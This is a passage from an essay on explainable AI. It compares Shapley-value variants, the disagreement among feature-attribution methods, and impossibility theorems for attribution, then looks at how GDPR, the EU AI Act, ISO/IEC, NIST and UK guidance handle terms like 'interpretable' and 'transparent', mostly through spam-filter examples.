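The drawback of the independent version is that computing it requires running the filter on emails that never occur, such as one that contains "money" and comes from a known sender. Critics of this version call such inputs "impossible data points". One can still read off what this filter would do with them, but the training data did not determine that behavior. A filter that blocked only emails with both attributes would have fitted the same data equally well.

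### True to the model or true to the data

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use the same function and the same two attributes to argue that the independent version is right and that conditioning is a mistake. They reason that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, so to learn what an input does, we should imagine setting it to some value while leaving the others as they usually are. If we only observe that the sender is unknown, we also learn that the email contains "money", and we credit the sender with the word's effect.

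Janzing and colleagues were also correcting a mismatch in SHAP. Its creators had justified it with the conditioned version, but because that was hard to compute, their software approximated it with the independent version. A user who relied on the published definition would therefore have been wrong about which question the software answered. Janzing and colleagues feared that others would change the software to fit the definition more closely, thinking this an improvement. As of 2026, TreeSHAP, the version for decision trees, still offers both options, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two give different results whenever attributes are correlated.

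Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that neither version is right in general. In one of their experiments, a linear model predicted whether people would die within five years from their age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so the independent version gave it no importance, but the conditional version gave it some because it is correlated with the inputs. Chen and colleagues think conditioning could help expose a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute its developers left out.

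They tested the two versions on two tasks. For loans, they trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's attributes by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. Following the independent ranking reduced the predicted risk far more. This result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model the independent value of an attribute is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

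where $\beta_i$ is its weight, $x_i$ the applicant's value and $\mu_i$ the average. That is exactly how much the score changes when one sets the attribute to its average. The attributes also included age, which no applicant can change.

The other task was to find genes that influence a drug response. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew the right answer. The conditioned ranking found more of the 40 than the independent one. The model had often used only one gene from a correlated group, and conditioning spread the credit over the whole group. However, the independent ranking also did better with a type of model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, so a biologist could change the model instead of the explanation.

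Chen and colleagues are right that the choice depends on the application, but their position is closer to Janzing and colleagues' than it appears. They agree that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI, where people want to know about the model itself. They also raise a different question, about the world that produced the data.

The disagreement matters in practice when the unused attribute is race. For a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, the independent version would give race an importance of exactly 0. The conditional version would generally give it some importance if race is correlated with those inputs. A company could truthfully report the zero while a critic reports the other number, so an auditor has to choose the version in advance.

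### The disagreement problem

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods, and 21 said that different methods had often given conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Most looked at the top five to ten attributes. They counted two explanations as conflicting if they listed different attributes, ranked them differently, or differed on whether an attribute had raised or lowered the output.

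Krishna and colleagues then measured how often this happens, using six methods on models for tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven attributes, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the attributes in roughly opposite orders. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words. On larger regions of photographs, the two methods they compared, LIME and a version of SHAP, agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But two methods that score single pixels had almost no correlation (0.001).

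They suggest that as models become more complex, methods may produce "differently false explanations". This assumes that there is one true explanation. They also found that on the COMPAS data, four of the methods split into two pairs, with strong agreement within each pair and strong disagreement between them, which points to a different cause of the disagreement.

Two explanations of the same model can both be exactly right and still rank its inputs differently, even when the model is a simple formula. Suppose a spam score is 3 times the number of times "prize" appears, plus the number of links, and an email has one "prize" and ten links. In this formula, the gradient is how much the score rises when a count goes up by one, which is 3 for "prize" and 1 for links. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives how much each count contributed to the score, compared with an email that has neither.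 That is 3 for "prize" and 10 for links, which reverses the order.

For a linear formula, the other two methods that Krishna and colleagues grouped give the same results as the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input, which leaves the gradient of a linear formula unchanged. Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a reference input to the actual one and adds up each attribute's effect along the way. If the reference is an email with no "prize" and no links, the result is the gradient multiplied by the input. In the study, SmoothGrad agreed with the gradient, and Integrated Gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input. Much of the disagreement therefore probably arose because the methods answer different questions.

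Two methods can even give the same feature opposite signs and both be correct. One interviewee had seen one method count a bankruptcy towards a loan denial and another count it against the denial. An applicant with one bankruptcy looks risky compared with the average applicant, but safe compared with people who have had three. The reference input, which sets the comparison, plays the same role as van Fraassen's contrast, and people are just as likely to leave it out.

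Few practitioners settled their disagreements this way. In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons were about a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were about whether the result matched the participant's intuition, which is a test of plausibility. A few participants came closer to asking what a method measures. One doubted that a gradient held anywhere except very near the input. Krishna and colleagues also report that 12 of 14 people (86%), a small sample, either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve disagreements in daily work or had no idea how to resolve them.

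Later work has looked for the choices behind the disagreements. Sarpong and Commey argue that every such method makes assumptions about what it means for an attribute to be absent, what to compare the input with, or how to move between the input and that comparison. In their example, the output is the product of two attributes, as in a filter that blocks an email only if it contains "money" and comes from an unknown sender. Each attribute gets half the credit when a blocked email is compared with one that has neither, but the unknown sender gets all of it when the comparison is with an email that contains "money" and comes from a known sender. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices.

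*GRANITE* (2026) takes a similar approach with four choices from a 2025 framework by Fumagalli and colleagues. It fixes two of them, which behaviour to explain and whether to score attributes singly or in groups. It counts two explanations as disagreeing only if they differ because of how they fill in missing attributes or treat interactions. The method looks for regions of the input space where these choices make no difference. A user whose input lies in such a region would not have to choose between versions, but she would have to know that it lies there.

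The choice of reference, or baseline, also matters within a single method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines models that detect floods in satellite radar images. It scores each region of an image by replacing it with a baseline value. If a region already matches the baseline, replacing it changes little, so it can get a low score even when it is important. Calm water looks dark in radar images, so a black baseline could give the flooded area a low score. The paper treats different baselines as ways to answer different scientific questions, which is reasonable as long as the researcher says which baseline she used.

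Some explanations disagree because the models differ, not because of the explanation method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make the same predictions. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of such pairs had at least one difference among their three most important attributes, and the figure was 87.6% when one model used trees and the other was linear. This measure counts even one difference in three, and only 8.0% of the pairs had no top attribute in common. But one difference can matter to someone who wants to change a decision, because one model's explanation may cite marital status where the other's cites age. The models really do use different attributes, like a filter that uses "money" and one that uses the sender, so an explanation of one model gives that person little information about what the next version will use.

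*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that explanation methods agree about it. Users then don't have to choose between conflicting results, and the agreement may be genuine if training has made the model simpler. But this agreement is not evidence that the explanations are true, since two methods can agree and both miss something. Hase and Shen make a related point about explanations that stay the same when the input changes slightly. If the model itself is sensitive to slight changes, a good explanation should show this.

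### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Naming the question doesn't remove every difficulty. Even if one chooses the independent version of the Shapley value and says so, its scores can be correct without showing the sender what to change. Suppose we replace the small filter with two variants, one that blocks emails with both attributes and one that blocks emails with either. For an email with both, the independent version gives (0.25, 0.25) under each filter, but deleting "money" gets the email past only the first.

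Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The result covers methods with two properties that their supporters usually count as advantages.

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each attribute, then each attribute gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

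SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorems also assume that attributes are continuous, or at least take more than a few values, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The type of model must be flexible enough to represent functions made of several straight pieces, as neural networks can. The theorems don't apply to the filter with two yes-or-no attributes or to a linear model, because both are too simple.

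A hypothetical spam filter that uses only the number of links illustrates the problem. Its spam probability rises steadily from 0.10 with no links to 0.90 with five, then falls to 0.70 with ten, because long newsletters have many links. The average probability over all mail is 0.26. Because the filter has only one attribute, completeness requires that attribute's attribution to equal the output minus the average.

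| Links in the email | Spam probability | Attribution | Effect of adding one link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0 | +0.16 |
| 7 | 0.82 | +0.56 | −0.04 |

The effect is large where the attribution is zero, and small and in the opposite direction where the attribution is large and positive. The attributions also depend on how the filter treats very different emails. If engineers changed how it treats emails with 30 links, the average would change, and so would the attribution for the email with one link, even though the filter would treat that email and its neighbours exactly as before.

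Bilodeau and colleagues use this freedom in their proof. They show that for any behaviour near an input and any attribution value, some model has both. So if a user has to decide between two behaviours, such as "more links raise the probability" and "more links lower it", there are models of each kind with identical attributions. In terms of error rates, any test that uses only the attribution satisfies

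$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among the possible models. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. A test with a sensitivity of 0.9 has a specificity of at most 0.1, which guessing could also achieve.

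This rules out two common inferences. A positive attribution does not generally mean that increasing the attribute would increase the output, and a zero attribution does not mean that the output is insensitive to the attribute. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers made the second inference, taking Shapley values close to zero to show that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival.

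The theorems concern the worst case, so they don't show that users will always do as badly as guessing. They also don't show that the attributions are wrong as Shapley values. To check whether attributions do better on trained networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, changed single attributes within 10% of their range, and compared the results with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

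Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes. It can still mislead about larger ones. At four links, the invented filter's gradient is positive, but going from four links to ten lowers the spam probability from 0.74 to 0.70.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing directly whether an attribute matters, by changing it at random many times and looking at the model's outputs. If each random change has a 10% chance of revealing an effect, 22 of them will reveal it with a probability of $1 - 0.9^{22}$, or about 90%. The method never finds an effect that isn't there. However, it requires a limit on how abruptly the model's output can change, and the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of attributes changed together. For a watermark of ten pixels, they estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires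 about 20,000 runs of the model.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated attributes, and suggests scoring groups instead of single attributes. This works well for the filter in the first example. If "money" and "unknown sender" count as one attribute, both versions of the Shapley value and the average over training runs give it 0.5, and removing it and retraining also lowers accuracy by 0.5. But the sender of a blocked email wanted to know which of the two to change, and the group score doesn't distinguish between them.

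### Explanations as statistics

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) offers a general account of why these methods cause confusion, treating an explanation as a statistic. Just as the mean reduces a long list of incomes to one number, SHAP reduces a complicated function to a short list of numbers, which may or may not be useful. A statistic has an "interpretation" if it formalises an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear.

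Counterfactual explanations pass this test, because everyone understands the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" Error rates and fairness measures also pass. Bordt and colleagues think feature attributions fail. Attribution methods are all supposed to measure which features are important, but they give such different results that they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

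They describe two ways to show that a formula captures an intuitive idea. One is convergence, where several independent attempts to define the idea turn out to be equivalent. This is partly why mathematicians accept the formal definition of a computable function. The other is derivation, where one lists the properties that any good definition must have and proves that only one formula has them all.

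Defenders of the Shapley value can point out that it is the only formula that satisfies four reasonable conditions. The values must add up to the total, interchangeable attributes must get equal values, an attribute that never changes $v$ must get zero, and the values for a sum of two games must be the sums of their values. These conditions determine how to divide the credit once someone has chosen the question and so defined $v$, the expected output given what one knows. They don't determine which definition to use, and under different definitions both (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25) satisfy them for the same filter.

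Bordt and colleagues go too far, though, when they infer from the divergence that feature attributions lack an interpretation. The mean and the median also give different answers about a typical income, and Bordt and colleagues use both as examples of statistics that people know how to interpret. For the small filter, each of the two versions of the Shapley value likewise answers a question that one can state in a sentence. For a large network, it is harder to say what question a given score answers, and a paper that introduces a new score should have to state that question.

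Bordt and colleagues recommend, much as Renftle and colleagues do, that people ask which specific questions they can answer with a model instead of whether it is "interpretable". They apply this advice to readable models too. A generalised additive model adds up a separate curve for each attribute, so a doctor can see from the curves how the predicted risk changes with age. But as with Rudin's rule list, reading the model is not enough to show whether it discriminates. Bordt and colleagues think people should use a direct measure where one exists, as it does for fairness, instead of inferring the answer from an explanation. They doubt that any statistic could capture something as broad as trust.

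The comparison with statistics also suggests that stating the question will not stop people from misreading the answer. A p-value is precisely defined as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, yet scientists often take it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Bordt and colleagues conclude that most explanations, with counterfactuals as an exception, will mainly help experts. This conclusion conflicts with the approach of researchers such as Liao and colleagues, who design explanations around the people who will use them. The experiments in which data scientists misread charts support Bordt and colleagues' concern, but suggest that technical training is not enough to prevent misreading.

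### A clear question with a false answer

Suppose a company publishes the conditioned scores for its filter with this sentence: "For each blocked email, the scores show which attributes the sender could change to get it accepted." The sentence specifies the filter's decision, the contrast and the use, so it can be tested. For a blocked email about money from an unknown sender, both scores are 0.25. The recipient adds the sender to her address book and has the email sent again. If the filter blocks only emails that have both attributes, the email arrives. If the filter uses only the word "money", it blocks the email again, and the company's claim is false. The scores are the same for both filters, so they can't be used to tell whether the claim is true.

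## Why laws, standards and research fields keep the broad words

Legislators and researchers have good reasons to keep using broad words such as "transparent" and "interpretable". A company can promise a precise answer about a product it already sells, but legislators have to write rules for products that nobody has built yet, and researchers often don't know what to ask about a model until they have studied it.

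### What a general word can do

In 1995 the European Union gave people a right to know "the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. It kept the phrase in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied the phrase to an automated credit assessment. A 1995 law that instead required a list of the rules a program had followed would have covered the expert systems of the time but few of the models that companies use now.

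This is a good reason to keep the names of methods out of a law, but a weaker reason to keep questions out, because questions last longer than methods. A rejected applicant could have asked "What would have had to be different for you to accept me?" in 1995, and can still ask it today, whether a neural network or a human clerk made the decision.

A general word is harder to replace with specific questions when people don't yet know what is wrong. Nobody would have thought to ask whether a classifier of messages about religion relied on the word "Posting". Ribeiro and colleagues discovered that it did because LIME listed whichever words mattered most. A list of questions written in advance covers only the problems its writers imagined. A general duty to explain also makes it harder for a company to answer every listed question while keeping quiet about a problem the list omits.

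Research fields need broad words because students and funders need terms to search for. In *A Global Taxonomy of Interpretable AI*, Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues go further and propose one terminology for engineers, lawyers and social scientists, partly to help regulators write clearer rules. They invited 18 experts to a public meeting in April 2021 and collected earlier definitions. Eight of the works they cite distinguish "interpretable" from "explainable", and six equate the two. They define interpretability in terms of making the process that generates a system's outcomes understandable to a human.

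The official vocabularies that followed use other definitions, so the proposal has not produced the shared standard that Graziani and colleagues hoped for. *Explainable AI Policy* concludes that the related terms hinder and confuse policy initiatives, and calls for guidance specific to each context.

### Two official vocabularies

*AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), matches three of the broad words to questions. Transparency can answer "what happened" in a system. Explainability can answer "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability can answer "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user.

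A provider that followed the framework might tell the recipient of the prize email that the filter had moved it to the spam folder, describe how the network computes its score, and add that the email resembled known frauds. These answers are more informative than the three labels, but the questions are still imprecise. NIST pairs "how" with explainability and "why" with interpretability. Rogha does the same, but the cheminformatics post does not. NIST also doesn't ask for a contrast, so "why" is as ambiguous as it was for Alice.

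The division is also uneven in how it treats training data. NIST discusses tracing a decision to subsets of that data under transparency, its word for "what" questions, but a recipient who wants to know which old emails led the filter to block hers would probably ask "why".

The companion Playbook is more specific, asking organisations what testing they have done to identify errors and limitations, and whether it was manual, automated or adversarial. A company can answer that with dates and results. The framework is better read as a set of labels, since the usable questions are in the Playbook.

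In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) jointly published *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*. The specification acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopts "explainability" as an umbrella term. It does so because companies have to comply with regulations that use different words for similar demands, and it is meant to help with all of them.

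It calls an AI system explainable if the system lets a particular audience understand why it behaves as it does. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) instead defined explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results. The five-node tree arguably fails this older definition because it does not express anything by itself, but it meets the newer one because a reader can understand its reasons directly.

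To apply the newer definition, a provider has to name the audience and the behaviour it wants to explain. A March 2025 ISO/IEC draft allowed "behaviour" to mean either one decision or a statistical property of all the decisions a system makes, so the thousand-leaf tree could be explainable in one respect and not in the other. The published specification also has headings for the audience's expertise and for the scope, completeness and depth of the information. Someone who filled them in would have specified much of a precise question, even though the definition itself supplies a label.

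A more serious weakness of the draft is that it allows an explanation to express either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies what affected the system's decision. A justification only has to be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not it played any part. For the filter that uses only sender domains, "It contains 'prize', as most frauds do" could be a justification for blocking an email, and therefore an explanation, although the filter never checks for the word.

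The draft separately defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the outcomes an explanation suggests match the system's decisions. But the rule about "prize" matched that filter's labels 97% of the time, so this measure would not expose it. A customer who receives an explanation should ask which of the two she has been given.

### The EU AI Act

Standards are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and on deployers, which use them. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness. Spam filters are not classed as high-risk, so these rules don't help a charity whose newsletter is blocked.

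Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. As a label, this is hardly more precise than "interpretable", but the article goes on to list what the instructions for use must contain. Among other things, the provider of a hiring system must be able to tell an employer

- what the system is for,
- how accurate it is, and by which measure,
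- which foreseeable circumstances could create risks,
- how well it works for particular groups of people, where appropriate,
- how people can oversee it.

These questions are answerable, and few require an explanation method. The provider must describe the system's ability to supply information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". The article is therefore a label followed by a fairly good list of questions, and a black box would not automatically violate it.

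Article 86 lets a person whom a decision significantly harms ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that the provider does not answer these requests. The provider's role is to supply the information the deployer needs, through the instructions that Article 13 requires.

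The question about the system's role is clear. An employer could answer that the system ranked 200 applicants and that a recruiter read only the first 20 applications. The "main elements" are harder to identify. They could be the attributes with the largest Shapley values or the ones that would have changed the result, and these can differ even for a filter with two inputs. Two employers could therefore use the same system on the same application and truthfully report different main elements. Courts or regulators will have to decide which question this half of the article requires employers to answer.

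The two articles also apply from different dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 13, for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for systems embedded in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
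| Article 86 | 2 August 2026, the Act's general date |

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives both postponed dates. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the first date was originally 2 August 2026. Article 86 keeps the general date because the amended *Article 113* does not list it among the exceptions.

The right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A deployer could therefore argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027. Even if that argument fails, the deployer may not yet have the information it needs, because the provider's duty to supply it has not begun.

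### What a court made of "the logic involved"

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) shows how a court can turn a broad phrase into something close to a question. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had rated the customer's finances as too weak. The customer asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" required by the GDPR in such cases. The dispute over what that phrase meant reached the Court of Justice, which ruled on 27 February 2025.

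The Court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to obtain the result. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Gilpin and colleagues' "complete" explanation of an image classifier, a printout of all its parameters and operations, would fail for the same reason.

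The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must be faithful. A justification that played no part in the decision would not meet that requirement, even though it would count as an explanation under ISO/IEC's draft. A surrogate model that only matched the agency's scores arguably would not either.

The Court also suggested that the Austrian court might accept an answer telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Such an answer is a counterfactual explanation. In an invented example, the phone company accepts anyone with a score of at least 500, and the customer has 470. The agency might report that the score would have been 515 without one unpaid bill, and 520 if the customer were 50 instead of 25.

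Only the first answer helps someone who wants a contract next year, but the second may be more useful to someone who thinks the refusal was unlawful, and the Court linked the right to information to the right to contest a decision. The phrase "a variation in the data" lets the company choose which variation to report, so the question still has to specify a scope and a purpose.

A company cannot refuse the request just by claiming that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. This rule affects models that are black boxes only because their owners keep them secret, which is how Rudin describes COMPAS.

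The GDPR's phrase reads as a label, and the judgment restates it as a question: "Which of my data did you use, and how did they lead to this result?" But by then the GDPR had applied for almost seven years, during which neither customers nor companies could be sure what an adequate answer was.

### Questions from the person affected

The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, issued non-binding guidance without waiting for a court ruling. It published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. The guidance sorts explanations into six types by what they tell the person affected, so each type can easily be turned into a question the customer who wanted a phone contract might ask.

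| Type of explanation | The customer's question |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Why did you refuse me? |
| Responsibility | Who developed and runs the system, and whom can I ask for a human review? |
| Data | Which data did you use in my case, and how? |
| Fairness | What have you done to prevent bias, and did you treat me equitably? |
| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable and secure is the system? |
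| Impact | How have you considered its effects on me and on society? |

Of all these official texts, this one reads most like a set of questions. It also shows how few of those questions a typical "explainable" product answers. Feature attributions and counterfactuals mainly help explain the rationale, and can show which data mattered. A company needs contact details to answer the question about responsibility, and test results to answer the one about performance.

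The regulator asks organisations to decide how much weight to give each type of explanation by considering the setting, the effect on the person, the data, the urgency of the decision and the audience. In citizens' juries held while the guidance was being prepared, participants cared more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice than in medical diagnosis, where they tended to put accuracy first. A law that made one question compulsory everywhere would ignore this difference. The guidance instead uses "explanation" for the general aim and lets each organisation decide which questions come first.

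The six types are still categories, not specific questions. "Why did you refuse me?" still needs a contrast and a way to test whether an answer is correct, as does asking why an email was blocked.

### The several meanings of "mechanistic"

Researchers have the same difficulty with the newer term "mechanistic interpretability", although it sounds more exact. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of it, two technical and two describing communities.

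A researcher might train a small classifier to predict, from a spam filter's internal activity, whether an email comes from a charity. This counts as mechanistic interpretability in some senses of the term but not others.

| Sense | What it includes | Does the charity classifier count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that makes a causal claim about how the model computes its output | Not until she shows that changing this activity changes the label |
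| Broad technical | Any study of a model's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work by the community that formed around the term | It depends on who she is |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research | Yes |

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the ambiguity to a divide between two communities. Researchers in language processing were already studying what neural networks represent when a separate community formed under the new name. Some of the earlier researchers have since adopted the name too, which produced its broadest sense.

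"Mechanistic" is fine as the name of a research community, but it can mislead a regulator or customer who assumes it means that someone has established a cause. A company could truthfully advertise "mechanistic monitoring of our filter" based on the charity classifier alone, even if the information about charities had no effect on what the filter blocked. "Changing this component changes the label for 30% of charity newsletters" would be a causal claim that a customer could check.

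### Communities that share a name and little else

A common name had not united research on interpretability by 2021. When Hase and Shen summarised the literature that year, they described three clusters of work, at the general machine-learning, language-processing and computer-vision conferences. The clusters mostly did not cite each other, even when their methods or evaluation procedures were extremely similar.

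A researcher who deletes words from an email and one who covers patches of a photograph are running nearly the same experiment, but they may publish in different places and describe their results in different terms. If both papers stated the question "Which parts of the input change the output when removed?", a reader of one could more easily find the other.

The question would also show which methods to compare. Researchers often say that a new feature attribution method is for "model debugging", but compare it only with other attribution methods. Hase and Shen think any such paper should also compare its method with CheckList, which finds faults in language models by running large sets of simple tests and produces no explanations. An engineer who wants to know where the filter fails doesn't care which category the best method belongs to.

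Vocabulary is only part of the problem. Hase and Shen point out that comparing different kinds of method for debugging would require expensive studies with experts, whereas researchers can score attribution methods automatically. Their account of the clusters is an impression from reading, not a count of citations, and the field has changed since. Orgad and colleagues mention a newer benchmark, MIB, that gives researchers their first common way to compare methods for locating the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. Still, the three clusters are evidence that a shared name does not by itself make people read each other's work.

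### Broad words for aims, questions for claims

These cases suggest a compromise in which people keep the broad words for fields and aims, but state a specific question when they make a claim about a particular method or product. "She works on interpretability" and "courts should use transparent models" would still be fine. "Our filter is explainable" would have to be replaced with a promise that a customer can test, such as a promise to list text changes that would get a blocked email delivered.

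Orgad and colleagues, who include Saphra and Wiegreffe, already write in much this way. They call work interpretability-oriented if it aims to explain or analyse an AI model, a definition broad enough to cover the whole field. They want researchers to specify the audience and the action on their checklist, and also where the action is likely to apply.

One objection to naming the question is that the company will choose an easy one. A credit agency might answer "Which data did you use?" perfectly and avoid "What would have changed the result?" A broad legal phrase helps because it lets a court reject a precise answer to the wrong question. For example, Dun & Bradstreet could not have satisfied the Court of Justice with an exact formula.

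The broad phrase creates years of uncertainty before a court interprets it. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compares laws that settle the details in advance, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, with laws that leave them to a court, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed. Precise rules take more effort to write, but vague standards take more effort each time someone has to apply them. Precise rules therefore tend to be worth writing for situations that occur often.

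On this reasoning, regulators should write out the questions for credit refusals and job applications, which are common and similar to each other. A general duty is better for systems that are new or rare. A law can also do both, as Article 13 does by following a general demand for transparency with a list of required information.

A label can be safe to use in a claim if someone has defined it by questions. IEEE 7001, a 2021 engineering standard on transparency, defines numbered levels for different groups of people. For users, level 3 roughly means that the system can answer "Why did you do that?", and level 4 that it can answer "What would you do if...?" A company that claims level 4 is making a more specific claim than one that says its system is transparent, although a customer would still need to know which alternative the system's "why" answers compare its action with.

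Aims and claims are hardest to tell apart in statements about compliance. "Our hiring system meets Article 13" is a claim about a product, and it depends on the words "sufficiently transparent". An employer can make it more precise by asking how accurate the system is for applicants over 50, and what a recruiter should do differently when an applicant scores 0.6 instead of 0.9. If the provider can't answer the second question, the employer has good reason to doubt that its recruiters can interpret the output.
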